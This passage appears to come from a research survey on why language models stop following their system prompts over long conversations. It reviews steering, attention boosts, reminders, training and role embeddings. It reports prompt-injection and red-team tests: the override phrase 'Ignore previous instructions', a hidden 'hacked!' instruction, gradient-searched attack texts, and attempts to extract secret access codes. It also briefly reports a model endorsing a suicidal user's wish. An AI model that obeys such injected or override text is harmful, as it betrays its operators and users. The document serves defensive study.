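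*Model vs. User* (2026) examined opposing values, such as universalism and power. In one condition, it steered both the assistant and the simulated user towards the value that the model normally favoured less. Assistants steered with vectors drifted back the least, and in several cases moved further towards the intended value. Those steered with a system prompt drifted back the most. The user was pushing in the same direction as the prompt, so contrary text from the user could not have caused this drift. The model seems to have returned to its own preference as the prompt lost influence.

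### Capping drift from the default persona

A gentler approach is to steer only when the hidden state leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their default character as a helpful assistant. They averaged a model's hidden states while it answered normally and again while it played characters such as a ghost or a jester, then subtracted the second average from the first. The further a hidden state lies along the resulting direction, v, the more the model is behaving like its default character.

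Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the hidden state h along this direction:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. The formula changes nothing if h·v is 7, but if h·v has dropped to 2, it adds 3v to h, which brings h·v back to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. They applied the cap in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

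Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Overall, scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these tests, so the balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving ability may be somewhat less favourable elsewhere.

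They also replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one original conversation, a simulated user in distress withdrew from other people, and Llama ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it encouraged the user to seek other people's support and treated the suicidal thoughts as serious distress.

This drift has a different cause from the loss of an instruction's influence. The models in Lu and colleagues' longer simulated conversations had no system prompt, so there was no instruction that could lose influence. They stayed close to the assistant character when users asked about code and moved away from it when users discussed their emotions or pressed the models about their consciousness. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position along the axis, but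 only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The models were mostly reacting to each message rather than drifting gradually.

Capping would also need changes before it could enforce an arbitrary system prompt. Each instruction would need its own direction and threshold, and a cap that holds the model near its default character could make it harder for the model to follow a prompt for a very different character.

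### Read too little, or too weak once read

Boosting attention to the instruction is meant for cases where the model draws too little information from it and would follow it if it drew more. Adding an activation vector also suits cases where the model reads the instruction but something else outweighs it, because the vector supplies or strengthens the effect that reading the instruction should have had.

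*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) shows why the success of either method doesn't identify the fault. Within a head, an earlier token's contribution to a possible next word depends on two factors:

contribution = attention weight × how strongly the token's value vector favours that word

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction to write French has an attention weight of 0.05 and favours "Je" with a strength of 4, so it contributes 0.2. The user's English has a weight of 0.4 and favours "I" with a strength of 1, so it contributes 0.4. Doubling either the instruction's weight or its strength would make the contributions equal (ignoring the small loss of weight elsewhere when the instruction's weight rises). Boosting attention can therefore make up for an instruction's weak effect, just as a steering vector can make up for too little attention. In the paper's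 example of a model obeying the user over the system prompt, attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in later layers, but this is a single case.

The cases where boosting fails are more informative about why instructions lose influence. If an instruction's value vectors don't favour the right words, extra attention to it doesn't help. SpotLight improved adherence to rules about structure but not to requests to be helpful or supportive, which Venkateswaran and Contractor attribute to the limits of the models' abilities. Boosting a ban could even backfire by strengthening the forbidden word, which already drew more attention than "Do not" in most of Rana's prompts. Ji and colleagues got the OpenWAM robot model to follow instructions again by amplifying a signal already present in its hidden states, which suggests that the instruction's effect had been too weak to determine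 the robot's actions.

The two methods also suit different instructions. A steering vector for French can act at every token, because the reply should always be in French. A rule to give the complaints desk's number when a customer mentions a refund applies only occasionally and requires an exact number. A vector applied at every token would tend to produce this behaviour where it didn't belong, and because the vector is an average over many examples, it might not preserve the digits. An attention boost leaves both the condition and the number in the prompt for the model to read.

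## Repeating the instruction, in experiments and in deployed products

A reminder is another copy or a summary of the instruction, placed later in the context. It requires only the ability to add text, whereas guidance, attention boosts and steering require access to the model's logits or internals.

### Why a reminder should help

If dilution causes the fading, a reminder helps by adding instruction tokens. Suppose attention is even, and a 50-token instruction appears at the start of the context and again every 1,000 tokens. Each stretch of 1,000 tokens then contains 50 instruction tokens and 950 others. These are the instruction's shares of attention at the end of a stretch, just before the next copy:

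| Length of text | One copy at the start | A copy every 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 5% | 5% |
| 5,000 tokens | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.05% | 5% |

The share is slightly higher just after each copy (9.5% after the second and 5.5% after the tenth), but it never falls below 5%.

If a model attended evenly to every token, an instruction's share of attention would depend on how many copies the context contained, not on where they were. A single reminder at the end of 100,000 tokens would raise that share from 0.05% to only 0.1%. If one late reminder restores adherence, the extra tokens alone are probably not the reason.

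A late reminder is also close to the text the model is about to write. Trained models often attend more to nearby tokens, so a recent copy of the instruction may have much more influence than a distant one.

A reminder also comes after any replies that broke the instruction, and Canaverde and colleagues' results suggest that examples contradicting an instruction do less harm when they come before it than when they come after it. If the user has let violations pass without objecting, as in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, a reminder makes clear that the instruction still applies.

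Because a reminder changes all these things at once, its success doesn't show why the instruction faded. A more informative experiment would compare two copies of the instruction at the top of the context with one at the top and one near the end. If the model spread its attention evenly over the context, both arrangements would work equally well. If the late copy worked better even when all the earlier replies had obeyed the instruction, examples of disobedience in the context could not explain the difference.

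### Wording, timing and placement

A summary takes less space than a full copy but may omit the rule that matters. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that had to investigate a failed software deployment and plan, but not carry out, a return to the previous version. In one run the prohibition stayed intact, and in another the agent had only a degraded version of its instructions. The runs took the same first two steps and diverged at the third, after the tool for the forbidden action became available. The second run isn't an example of fading, because the information was no longer in the context.

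*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reports a similar problem in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Early versions summarised the whole history and lost file paths and variable names. Errors accumulated as OpenDev summarised earlier summaries, so it now writes a new summary from the full history every five messages and keeps the latest exchanges word for word.

The simplest schedule inserts a reminder at fixed intervals, but this uses tokens on rules that don't currently apply. An event-driven reminder appears only when a particular condition arises. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to delete a file only after backing it up. The software attaches this rule to the deletion tool and checks it when the agent tries to delete the file. A simpler method in the same paper adds one general instruction telling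 the model to find earlier requirements that still apply and follow them.

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) argues that the surrounding software should decide when to insert stored information, using triggers such as a file path or an event. According to the paper, letting agents look things up with memory tools has not worked well. An event trigger would suit the rule about giving customers the complaints desk's number, because the word "refund" could activate it. A ban on bullet points has no natural trigger because it applies to every reply.

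Developers also have to choose whether to put the reminder in the user's turn or in a system message. Bui found that OpenDev followed reminders noticeably more often when they appeared as user messages, though he gives no figures. He suggests that a late system message stands out less. But users can forge text in their own turn, and the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* warns the model that users may add tagged text that claims to come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers can add an instruction later in a conversation with system-level authority.

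### Costs

A 50-token reminder every 1,000 tokens takes up 5% of the context, but repeating a 2,000-token system prompt after every 1,000 tokens of conversation would take up two thirds.

The price of reminders depends on caching, in which a service reuses its earlier work on an unchanged opening of the context. Suppose a developer adds a 50-token reminder at each of 100 turns and leaves them all in place. Each turn includes all the earlier reminders, so the model receives 252,500 reminder tokens in total, of which only 5,000 are new. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page, cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal input price for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. At that rate, the reminders cost as much as about 17,400 ordinary input tokens, excluding any charge for storing them.

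Deleting old reminders saves context space but can require more computation. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, removing or editing an earlier message invalidates the cache from that point onward.

Too many reminders can also keep a model from doing its task. Before OpenDev limited its reminders, some appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them. OpenDev now reminds the agent about unfinished tasks at most twice and about recovering from an error at most three times.

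### Tests in long conversations and agent runs

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. According to the abstract, this restores compliance, but the paper reports no test of it. The intervals come from the turn at which compliance with the ban on bullet points fell to 50%, so the model would already be breaking the ban about half the time when a reminder arrived. Qwen often broke it even at turn 5, so frequent reminders might not make the model reliable.

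*Drift No More?* (2025) tested reminders in multi-turn conversations and found that simple restatements of the goal consistently brought models' behaviour closer to that of GPT-4.1, which the paper calls an imperfect reference. Because the reference was another model's behaviour, the result measures similarity to that model more directly than adherence to an instruction.

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests reminders in long coding tasks. Software checks the result of each action and may insert a reminder before the agent's next decision. Fixed rules detect obvious errors, and another model judges less obvious cases, inserting a reminder only if it is at least 90% confident that one is appropriate. With these reminders, Qwen3.5-4B solved an average of 39.2% of tasks across three software-repair benchmarks, compared with 36.6% without them.

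This gain comes from more than repetition, because many of the reminders contain new advice. For example, if the agent's edit fails because the text to be replaced appears in several places, the reminder is to try again with a longer excerpt.

Luo and colleagues also compared reminders for a single decision with global reminders that stayed in view throughout a task. The single-decision reminders generally helped more, and using both helped most. The global reminders contained test results from an earlier failed attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

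Reminders placed close to the decision often failed. On 200 tasks, the original model corrected or avoided the relevant error after 45.8% of reminders. After training that included examples of following reminders, the rate was 77.1%. Each reminder followed a detected error, so these cases were probably harder than usual. Still, distance cannot explain why the original model failed to follow more than half of the reminders.

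A reminder may also come too late to undo earlier mistakes. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* uses the term "lock-in" for drift that persists after a corrective step. If a research proposal already includes a forbidden component, repeating the rule doesn't remove that component.

### Repeating constraints after reasoning

Fu and colleagues tested whether reasoning models follow a constraint better when it appears closer to the answer. After a model finished reasoning about a math problem, they added the word "Wait" and repeated the constraint.

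| Model | All constraints met | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% → 21.7% | 31.7% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% → 59.3% | 70.0% → 63.8% |

A third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, benefited much less. The share of individual constraints it met rose from 32.3% to 33.1%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

The word "Wait" probably didn't cause the improvement in adherence. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues used it several times to prolong the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and adherence fell. But "Wait" may have contributed to the loss in problem-solving, because it made the models resume reasoning they had finished. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length at that point would help separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the constraint.

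*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) compares restating the constraints in the prompt with inserting guiding text at the start of the model's reasoning. The inserted text improved several reasoning models' scores on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions.

### Repeating the whole prompt

Repetition can help even before an instruction's influence has had time to fade. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with the entire prompt given twice in a row. With reasoning switched off, repetition improved performance in 47 of 70 tests and made it significantly worse in none, without making the answers longer.

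The paper's explanation is that a token can attend only to tokens before it. In a list of eight rules, the model processes the first rule without access to the eighth. In a second copy of the list, every rule comes after all eight originals, so the model can use the whole list when processing each one. With reasoning switched on, repetition had little or no effect. The paper notes that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request themselves, which may already provide much of the benefit.

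*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets. The two results may be compatible, because repeating the whole prompt lets the model process the background material again with the question already in view, while repeating only the question does not.

In a reminder experiment, repeating the full system prompt might improve adherence by helping the model understand its rules better, even if their influence had not faded. Giving the prompt twice at the start would control for this.

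### Reminders in deployed systems

Developers of AI products have long advised putting instructions near the end of long prompts. *Long context prompting tips* (Willison, 2024) quotes Anthropic's advice to place documents of roughly 20,000 tokens or more above the question and instructions. Anthropic said that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in its tests. Its *Prompting best practices* still advises on how to arrange prompts of that length. Putting the instruction after the documents moves it without adding a copy, so any benefit must come from its position, not from extra instruction tokens.

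Bui uses the term "instruction fade-out" for the problem in coding agents. In sessions with more than 15 tool calls, he consistently saw agents neglect parts of their system prompt. An agent told to run tests after every edit would do so at first and later stop. Before each new call to the model, OpenDev checks for eight conditions, such as the agent ignoring a failed action, reading files repeatedly without making progress, or declaring a task complete with items still on its list. If it finds one, it inserts a short message about that problem. Specific advice worked better than a general "try again".

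In long chats, Anthropic also adds a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions, according to the company's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 2026. Claude should follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, as copied by jc-aiwiki, says that deep in a long session the model occasionally ends a turn by stating what it will do without doing it. For systems that run without supervision, the guide suggests a "system reminder" that the user isn't watching and that the model should carry out reversible actions without asking.

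These examples show that developers encounter the problem and consider reminders worth using. They don't show how much reminders help or why. Bui says reminders resolved each failure he had seen, but he reports no compliance rates. OpenDev's reminders add specific advice as well as bringing instructions closer to the text the model is writing.

Products sometimes add instructions late in a conversation for reasons other than earlier instructions losing influence. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for Claude Code, the product adds some instructions as conversation messages because changing the system prompt would invalidate the cache. Doing so would save money even if the system prompt never lost influence.

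Published documents also leave out some of the text that companies insert. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that were missing from its published prompt. According to the model's reply, the rules came from additional blocks of instructions that depend on which features are active.

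Newer models may need fewer standing instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. A shorter prompt takes fewer tokens to repeat, but this change doesn't show whether the remaining instructions still lose influence as the model writes.

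### Objections from users

Some users have noticed Anthropic's long-conversation reminders and objected to them. *The long conversation problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, complains that the reminder appeared in Claude's displayed reasoning, where people could read instructions telling Claude to be less enthusiastic, look for flaws in users' thinking and watch for symptoms of mental illness. The article calls this surveillance.

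Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post from a community of people who have relationships with AI systems, reports that many users began encountering the reminders again in 2026. It says Anthropic adds them silently when a conversation passes a certain length or an automatic classifier flags something. Neither source shows how many users object.

The complaints are partly objections to what the reminder tells Claude to do, not just to its repetition. A reminder that only restated familiar rules might draw fewer complaints. But if a model had drifted far from those rules, a successful reminder would still change its tone abruptly, and the user might experience that as a new restriction.

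## Training models to keep following their instructions

Developers have to insert reminders into every long conversation, and guidance and attention boosts have to run at every token. Training changes the model itself, so it could reduce drift without extra work during a conversation. There is also reason to expect training to help, because people use models in long conversations but developers train them largely on short ones. If most training examples contain one request and one reply, the instruction nearly always comes just before the text it governs, and the model gets little practice at following an instruction from twenty messages earlier.

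Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, point out this mismatch in the published training recipes of open models. They measured its effect by having a model answer the same request twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages. The request made sense without the conversation, so the model didn't have to remember anything. GPT-4.1 then judged which answer was better. For nine of the ten models tested, including GPT-5.2, it preferred the answer given without the conversation more than half the time.

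Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on 10,000 synthetic conversations. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.0% to 24.1% at the end of conversations. On single requests it rose only from 23.9% to 25.1%, so the training mainly helped at the end of conversations. The quality of the model's answers also declined less from turn to turn. However, its score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, fell from 81.3% to 76.7%. Adding conversations during later preference training avoided this loss.

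These results support the mismatch hypothesis for the general quality of answers. They don't show that instructions keep their influence longer, because the conversations contained no standing instruction.

### Ghost Attention

Meta tried to train this ability directly in 2023. Early versions of its Llama 2-Chat models tended to lose an initial instruction after a few turns. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a remedy called Ghost Attention (GAtt), which has four steps:

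1. Take an existing dialogue and attach an instruction, such as "Act as Napoleon", to every user message.
2. Have the current model write a reply with all these copies in view.
3. Delete the instruction from every message except the first.
4. Train the model to produce the same reply from the edited dialogue, without training it on the earlier turns.

The model learns to reply as if the user had just repeated the instruction. Meta left the earlier turns out of the training loss because the assistant's messages there didn't match the instruction. So GAtt may also have taught the model to follow an instruction even when the context contains replies that don't.

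The training instructions covered hobbies, languages and public figures. To test GAtt, people asked the model about the hobby or identity assigned in the first message, with questions such as "What is your favorite hobby?" The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Turn | Without GAtt | With GAtt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

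This tests whether the model still follows instructions as a conversation gets longer, but the test is fairly easy because a direct question prompts the model to look for the answer, whereas nothing cues it to keep following an instruction to speak French. All the conversations were also shorter than 4,048 tokens. For kinds of instruction outside the training data, such as "Always answer with Haiku", Meta gives only successful examples.

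Li and colleagues' later experiments suggest that GAtt did not solve the problem. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. It had presumably received GAtt training, since Meta introduced the method after the third of five rounds of training on human feedback. The system prompts in these experiments were more varied than GAtt's training instructions, and the other chatbot's messages could pull the model away from its prompt.

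Meta also compared attention with and without GAtt in a dialogue that began with "Act as Oscar Wilde". The model trained with GAtt kept strong attention on the instruction for longer. But the comparison used the highest attention anywhere in the network, so a few heads could account for the difference.

Drift remains common in newer models, as Canaverde and colleagues found in their 50-turn conversations.

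### Long contexts and old instructions

Adding long conversations to the training data may not be enough if the instructions in them are still recent. An experiment with the steering module from *DIAL*, which pushes replies towards a chosen concept, illustrates this. Besides the version trained on single replies, the researchers trained a second version in the same way, but with one to four unrelated conversation turns before half of the requests.

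They did the same with a LoRA, a small set of added weights that modifies the model's own. The table shows scores from ten-turn conversations that specified the concept only at the start. The scores run from 0 to 2 and reflect whether a reply expresses the concept, answers the request and reads fluently.

| Method | Training data | Score at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | None | 0.25 |
| Steering module | Single replies | 0.75 |
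| Steering module | Half with earlier turns | At least 1.33 |
| LoRA | Single replies | 0.16 |
| LoRA | Half with earlier turns | 0.12 |

When the steering module's training data included earlier turns, the module scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, so its drift almost disappeared. This is good evidence that a mismatch in context length can cause drift.

But unlike an ordinary model, the module reads a stored copy of the instruction at every token, so the instruction never gets further away. The extra training probably taught the module to work with the hidden states that occur in long conversations.

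The LoRA had to get the concept from a line at the start of its first reply, and it lost the concept at turn 2 with either kind of training. The added turns were unrelated to the request, so this line presumably still came directly before the reply that the LoRA was trained to write. If so, its training included long contexts but no examples, like those in GAtt's data, of an old instruction applying to a new reply.

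### Rewarding adherence throughout a conversation

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If training covers whole conversations, the model also encounters the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to keep Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in character as a patient, a student or a conversation partner. A larger Llama model judged whether each message fitted the persona in the prompt, and that judgment was the reward. Training raised consistency with the prompt by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% in open conversation. Supervised training and an offline preference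 method produced smaller gains.

The tests included conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 turns, and Abdulhai and colleagues report that consistency stayed high as the conversations grew longer. This makes the study one of the few direct tests of training against drift. One limitation is that the reward and the main evaluation both relied on a language model's judgment, although a small human evaluation agreed with the results. Another is that the test conversations used existing personas, so the model may have learned to play these kinds of characters rather than to follow any persona in its prompt.

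Fading may not have caused the original inconsistency either. Simulated patients with depression tended to become cheerful after a few turns, even though the software reminded the model of its role at every step. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that earlier training had biased the model toward cheerful, helpful responses. Training that counteracts such a bias could help a model follow its instructions without making it any better at using distant text.

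Training on single requests can also help in conversations, which complicates the mismatch hypothesis. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters on single requests that each came with a list of criteria. Their reward was

reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

where c is the share of criteria that the reply meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. With ten criteria, a reply that meets nine earns 0.6 and one that meets all ten earns 1. Meeting the last criterion is therefore worth much more than meeting any other, which discourages the model from dropping a single instruction.

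After this training, the model's score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, rose from 58.3% to 66.6%. It gained about as much on a benchmark of single requests similar to its training data. Before training, the model often answered the latest message but ignored a requirement from an earlier one, and it did this less often after training. The training requests often included source material, so they may have given the model practice in following instructions separated from the answer by other text. Mehta and Chen report overall scores, which don't show whether adherence still declined from turn to turn.

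*StateWise* compares the two kinds of training data more directly. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 88.7% of active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth, although the number of constraints also changed between turns. The table shows averages over test conversations of four to eight turns, which included some kinds of constraint absent from training.

| Training | Active constraints followed | Withdrawn constraints still followed |
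|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Single requests | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Conversations | 87.8% | 27.7% |
| Conversations, with a written list of constraints | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| The same, plus preference training | 83.4% | 9.4% |

Training on single requests produced more than half as much gain as training on conversations, so some failures in conversations seem to come from a general weakness in following constraints. These averages cannot show whether either kind of training made the decline in instruction following less steep.

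The last column shows that models trained to keep following instructions may also keep following ones the user has withdrawn. The preference stage addressed this risk with pairs of replies written by the model itself. In most pairs, the rejected reply followed a withdrawn rule and the preferred one followed only the current rules. Leaving replies that followed withdrawn rules out of the training examples had not been enough, because the model also needed examples of what to avoid.

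### Training models to rank their instructions

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on a hierarchy that ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. OpenAI later added a level for developers between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy by starting with all possible replies and going through the roles from highest to lowest. Let B be the set of replies still allowed and C the set that satisfies the next role's instructions:

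new B = B ∩ C, if any reply is in both sets

new B = B, otherwise

If the system prompt requires French and the user asks for fewer than 100 words, the model should write a short reply in French. If the user asks for English, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request and write in French.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this policy with reinforcement learning. Each task had a simple high-priority instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program that checked the reply. A second model wrote a lower-priority message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tested it, and revised it based on the result, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved.

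After training, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On a set of multi-turn conversations where the system prompt and the user conflicted, the score rose from 84% to 95%. Human testers found a successful attack on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after it. In ordinary chats, the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell modestly, from 71% to 66%.

The training also made reminders less useful. For the original GPT-5-Mini, repeating the high-priority instruction after the conflicting message improved robustness but slightly reduced capability. For the trained model, such safeguards brought little further benefit and lowered capability more, and some reduced robustness.

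None of these results are reported separately for early and late turns. Hierarchy training should help most when a user's messages conflict with the system prompt. It should help less when no message conflicts with the instruction but the model starts using bullet points again. It also doesn't protect a user's early instructions from later ones, because in OpenAI's version the model follows the later of two conflicting instructions with equal authority.

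Several newer methods vary the training examples. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a separate model rewrites half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and the model being trained has to reason about how the instructions relate before it answers. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found that existing training sets lacked cases where two sources set different goals rather than different constraints on the same task. Adding such cases helped Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B handle conflicts in tasks they had not seen in training.

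*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* lists other approaches, including one that retrains only the attention heads most sensitive to conflicts. It also cites evidence that merely describing the hierarchy in the prompt has little effect. All of this work mainly concerns which instruction prevails, not how long an instruction keeps its influence.

### Marking every token's role

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) changes the architecture to label every token with its role, instead of relying only on the markers at the system prompt's boundaries. The model learns one vector for each role and adds it to the token's usual vector at the input:

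input vector = token vector + role vector

The network therefore receives different numbers for the word "French" in a system prompt than in a user's message, and later attention layers can use the difference. The model learns the role vectors during instruction tuning. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second set of learned role vectors, which another module uses to represent the hierarchy in more detail.

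Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, argue that a role signal given only at the input may lose effect as it passes through the layers. Their method, AIR, adds a new role vector at every layer:

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + S_j[k_i]

Here x(i, j) is the vector of token i as it enters layer j, k_i is the token's privilege level, and S_j is layer j's table of learned vectors, one per level. AIR adds one more of these vectors after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, three privilege levels require 33 × 3 × 4,096 extra parameters, or about 400,000, which is 0.005% of the model.

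Kariyappa and Suh tested AIR against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is supposed to process, such as an email. They took three models without instruction tuning, taught them to follow instructions, and then trained them to ignore injected ones. For this last stage, they used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

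The hidden instruction was to print "hacked!" Simple attacks, such as "Ignore previous instructions", almost never worked after training, however the model received the role signal. The choice of signal did make a difference against a much stronger attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for a 100-token text that makes the model follow the instruction. The table shows how often this attack succeeded.

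| Model and training | Markers at boundaries | Role vectors at input | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Kariyappa and Suh say that AIR cut the success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with the next best method, but in the last row the factor is only about 1.4. The quality of ordinary answers mostly stayed the same, though it fell by 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT.

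The gain doesn't prove that the input signal weakens, because Kariyappa and Suh did not measure the signal from layer to layer. AIR also gives the model 33 sets of role vectors to learn instead of one, and each layer can learn vectors that suit its own computations, which could help even if the original signal reached the last layer intact. A signal that withstands ordinary text might still fail against an attack optimised to defeat it.

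A result from Qwen does fit the weakening account. AIR's role vectors initially had too little effect because the vectors inside the network were much larger, and starting with role vectors five times as large improved the defence. Updates from later layers could outweigh a small vector added at the input in the same way.

A better test would be to swap the role label and measure how much the hidden states change at each layer, as Ji and colleagues did with instructions in their robot models. Researchers could also add role vectors only in the early layers, which produced most of the benefit of Ji and colleagues' LDS training. If AIR works similarly, the role vectors in its later layers may contribute little.

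AIR is also untested on instruction drift. Kariyappa and Suh used only single exchanges, and they gave system and user instructions the same privilege level, so their models did not learn to rank a system prompt above a user's messages. With separate levels, role vectors could help attention heads find the system prompt in a long conversation. But if the vectors only raised its attention scores by a fixed amount, they would delay dilution without stopping it.

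## Head-to-head tests of guidance, attention boosts, repetition and training

Guidance, attention boosts, reminders and training have each improved adherence in at least one experiment, but the gains are hard to compare because the models, instructions and text lengths differed. A strong setting of one remedy will also often beat a weak setting of another. A fair comparison requires testing every remedy on the same model and conversations, and finding some way to equalize the resources they use.

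### Remedies matched by their cost

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared guidance, split-softmax and reminders on LLaMA2-70B-chat in eight-round conversations. Each method had its own strength setting. For reminders, this was the probability of inserting the full system prompt before each user message, so a setting of 0.5 would add about four extra copies by the end of a conversation.

As each of the three remedies became more effective, accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell further. Reminders and split-softmax improved average adherence by similar amounts when the loss of accuracy was small, but split-softmax did best when the loss was larger.

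When each remedy was set to lower the MMLU score by about 0.5, guidance helped a great deal in the first round, but the benefit did not last in long conversations. Split-softmax did better than reminders early in the conversation but worse later.

This pattern fits how the remedies work. Guidance has less to amplify once the prompt gap shrinks, split-softmax slows dilution without stopping it, and reminders become more useful as the original prompt gets further away. But Li and colleagues did not measure the prompt gap, so this explanation of why guidance failed is an inference. A γ low enough to reduce MMLU scores only slightly may also have been too weak to overcome the other chatbot's text in later rounds.

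The evidence is limited because it comes from one old model and five system prompts, paired in all 20 possible orders. MMLU also doesn't measure some drawbacks, such as the context space that reminders use and the second run that guidance needs. The MMLU questions came early, when few reminders had accumulated, so reminders may reduce accuracy more later on.

### Training on realistic system prompts

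Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared guidance with training, using system prompts that people had written for real chatbots. They focused on guardrails, which they define as instructions that a reply clearly either follows or breaks. "Respond only in English" is a guardrail, but a general request to be funny isn't.

The RealGuardrails dataset draws on OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, and on HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. It has 1,850 system prompts for training and 14 for testing, with an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. For each training prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that conflicted with the guardrails and five that didn't. GPT-4o then answered them.

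Mu and colleagues used these answers in supervised fine-tuning, along with about 130,000 examples from other datasets. For preference training with DPO, they paired nearly 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers with poor answers from Mistral 7B, which broke guardrails more often. They added 20,000 pairs from other sources.

They tested the resulting models in five main ways:

- Handwritten: 239 user messages, some of which openly conflict with the system prompt. About half of the cases add a list of banned words.
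- Distractors: 504 cases that put 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, into the conversation.
- Constraints: a version of IFEval that moves the constraints into the system prompt and leaves the task in the user's message.
- Rules: attempts to make the model break a rule, such as keeping a key secret from unauthorised users.
- Access code: material from an online game in which players try to extract an access code or get in without it. The model must also admit users who give the right code.

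GPT-4o graded the handwritten and distractor cases, and its grades matched the researchers' in 94% of a sample of 134 replies. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's pass rate on each test, in percent.

| Version | Handwritten | Distractors | Constraints | Rules | Access code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 66.2 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.6 | 29.2 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
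| DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| Both | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

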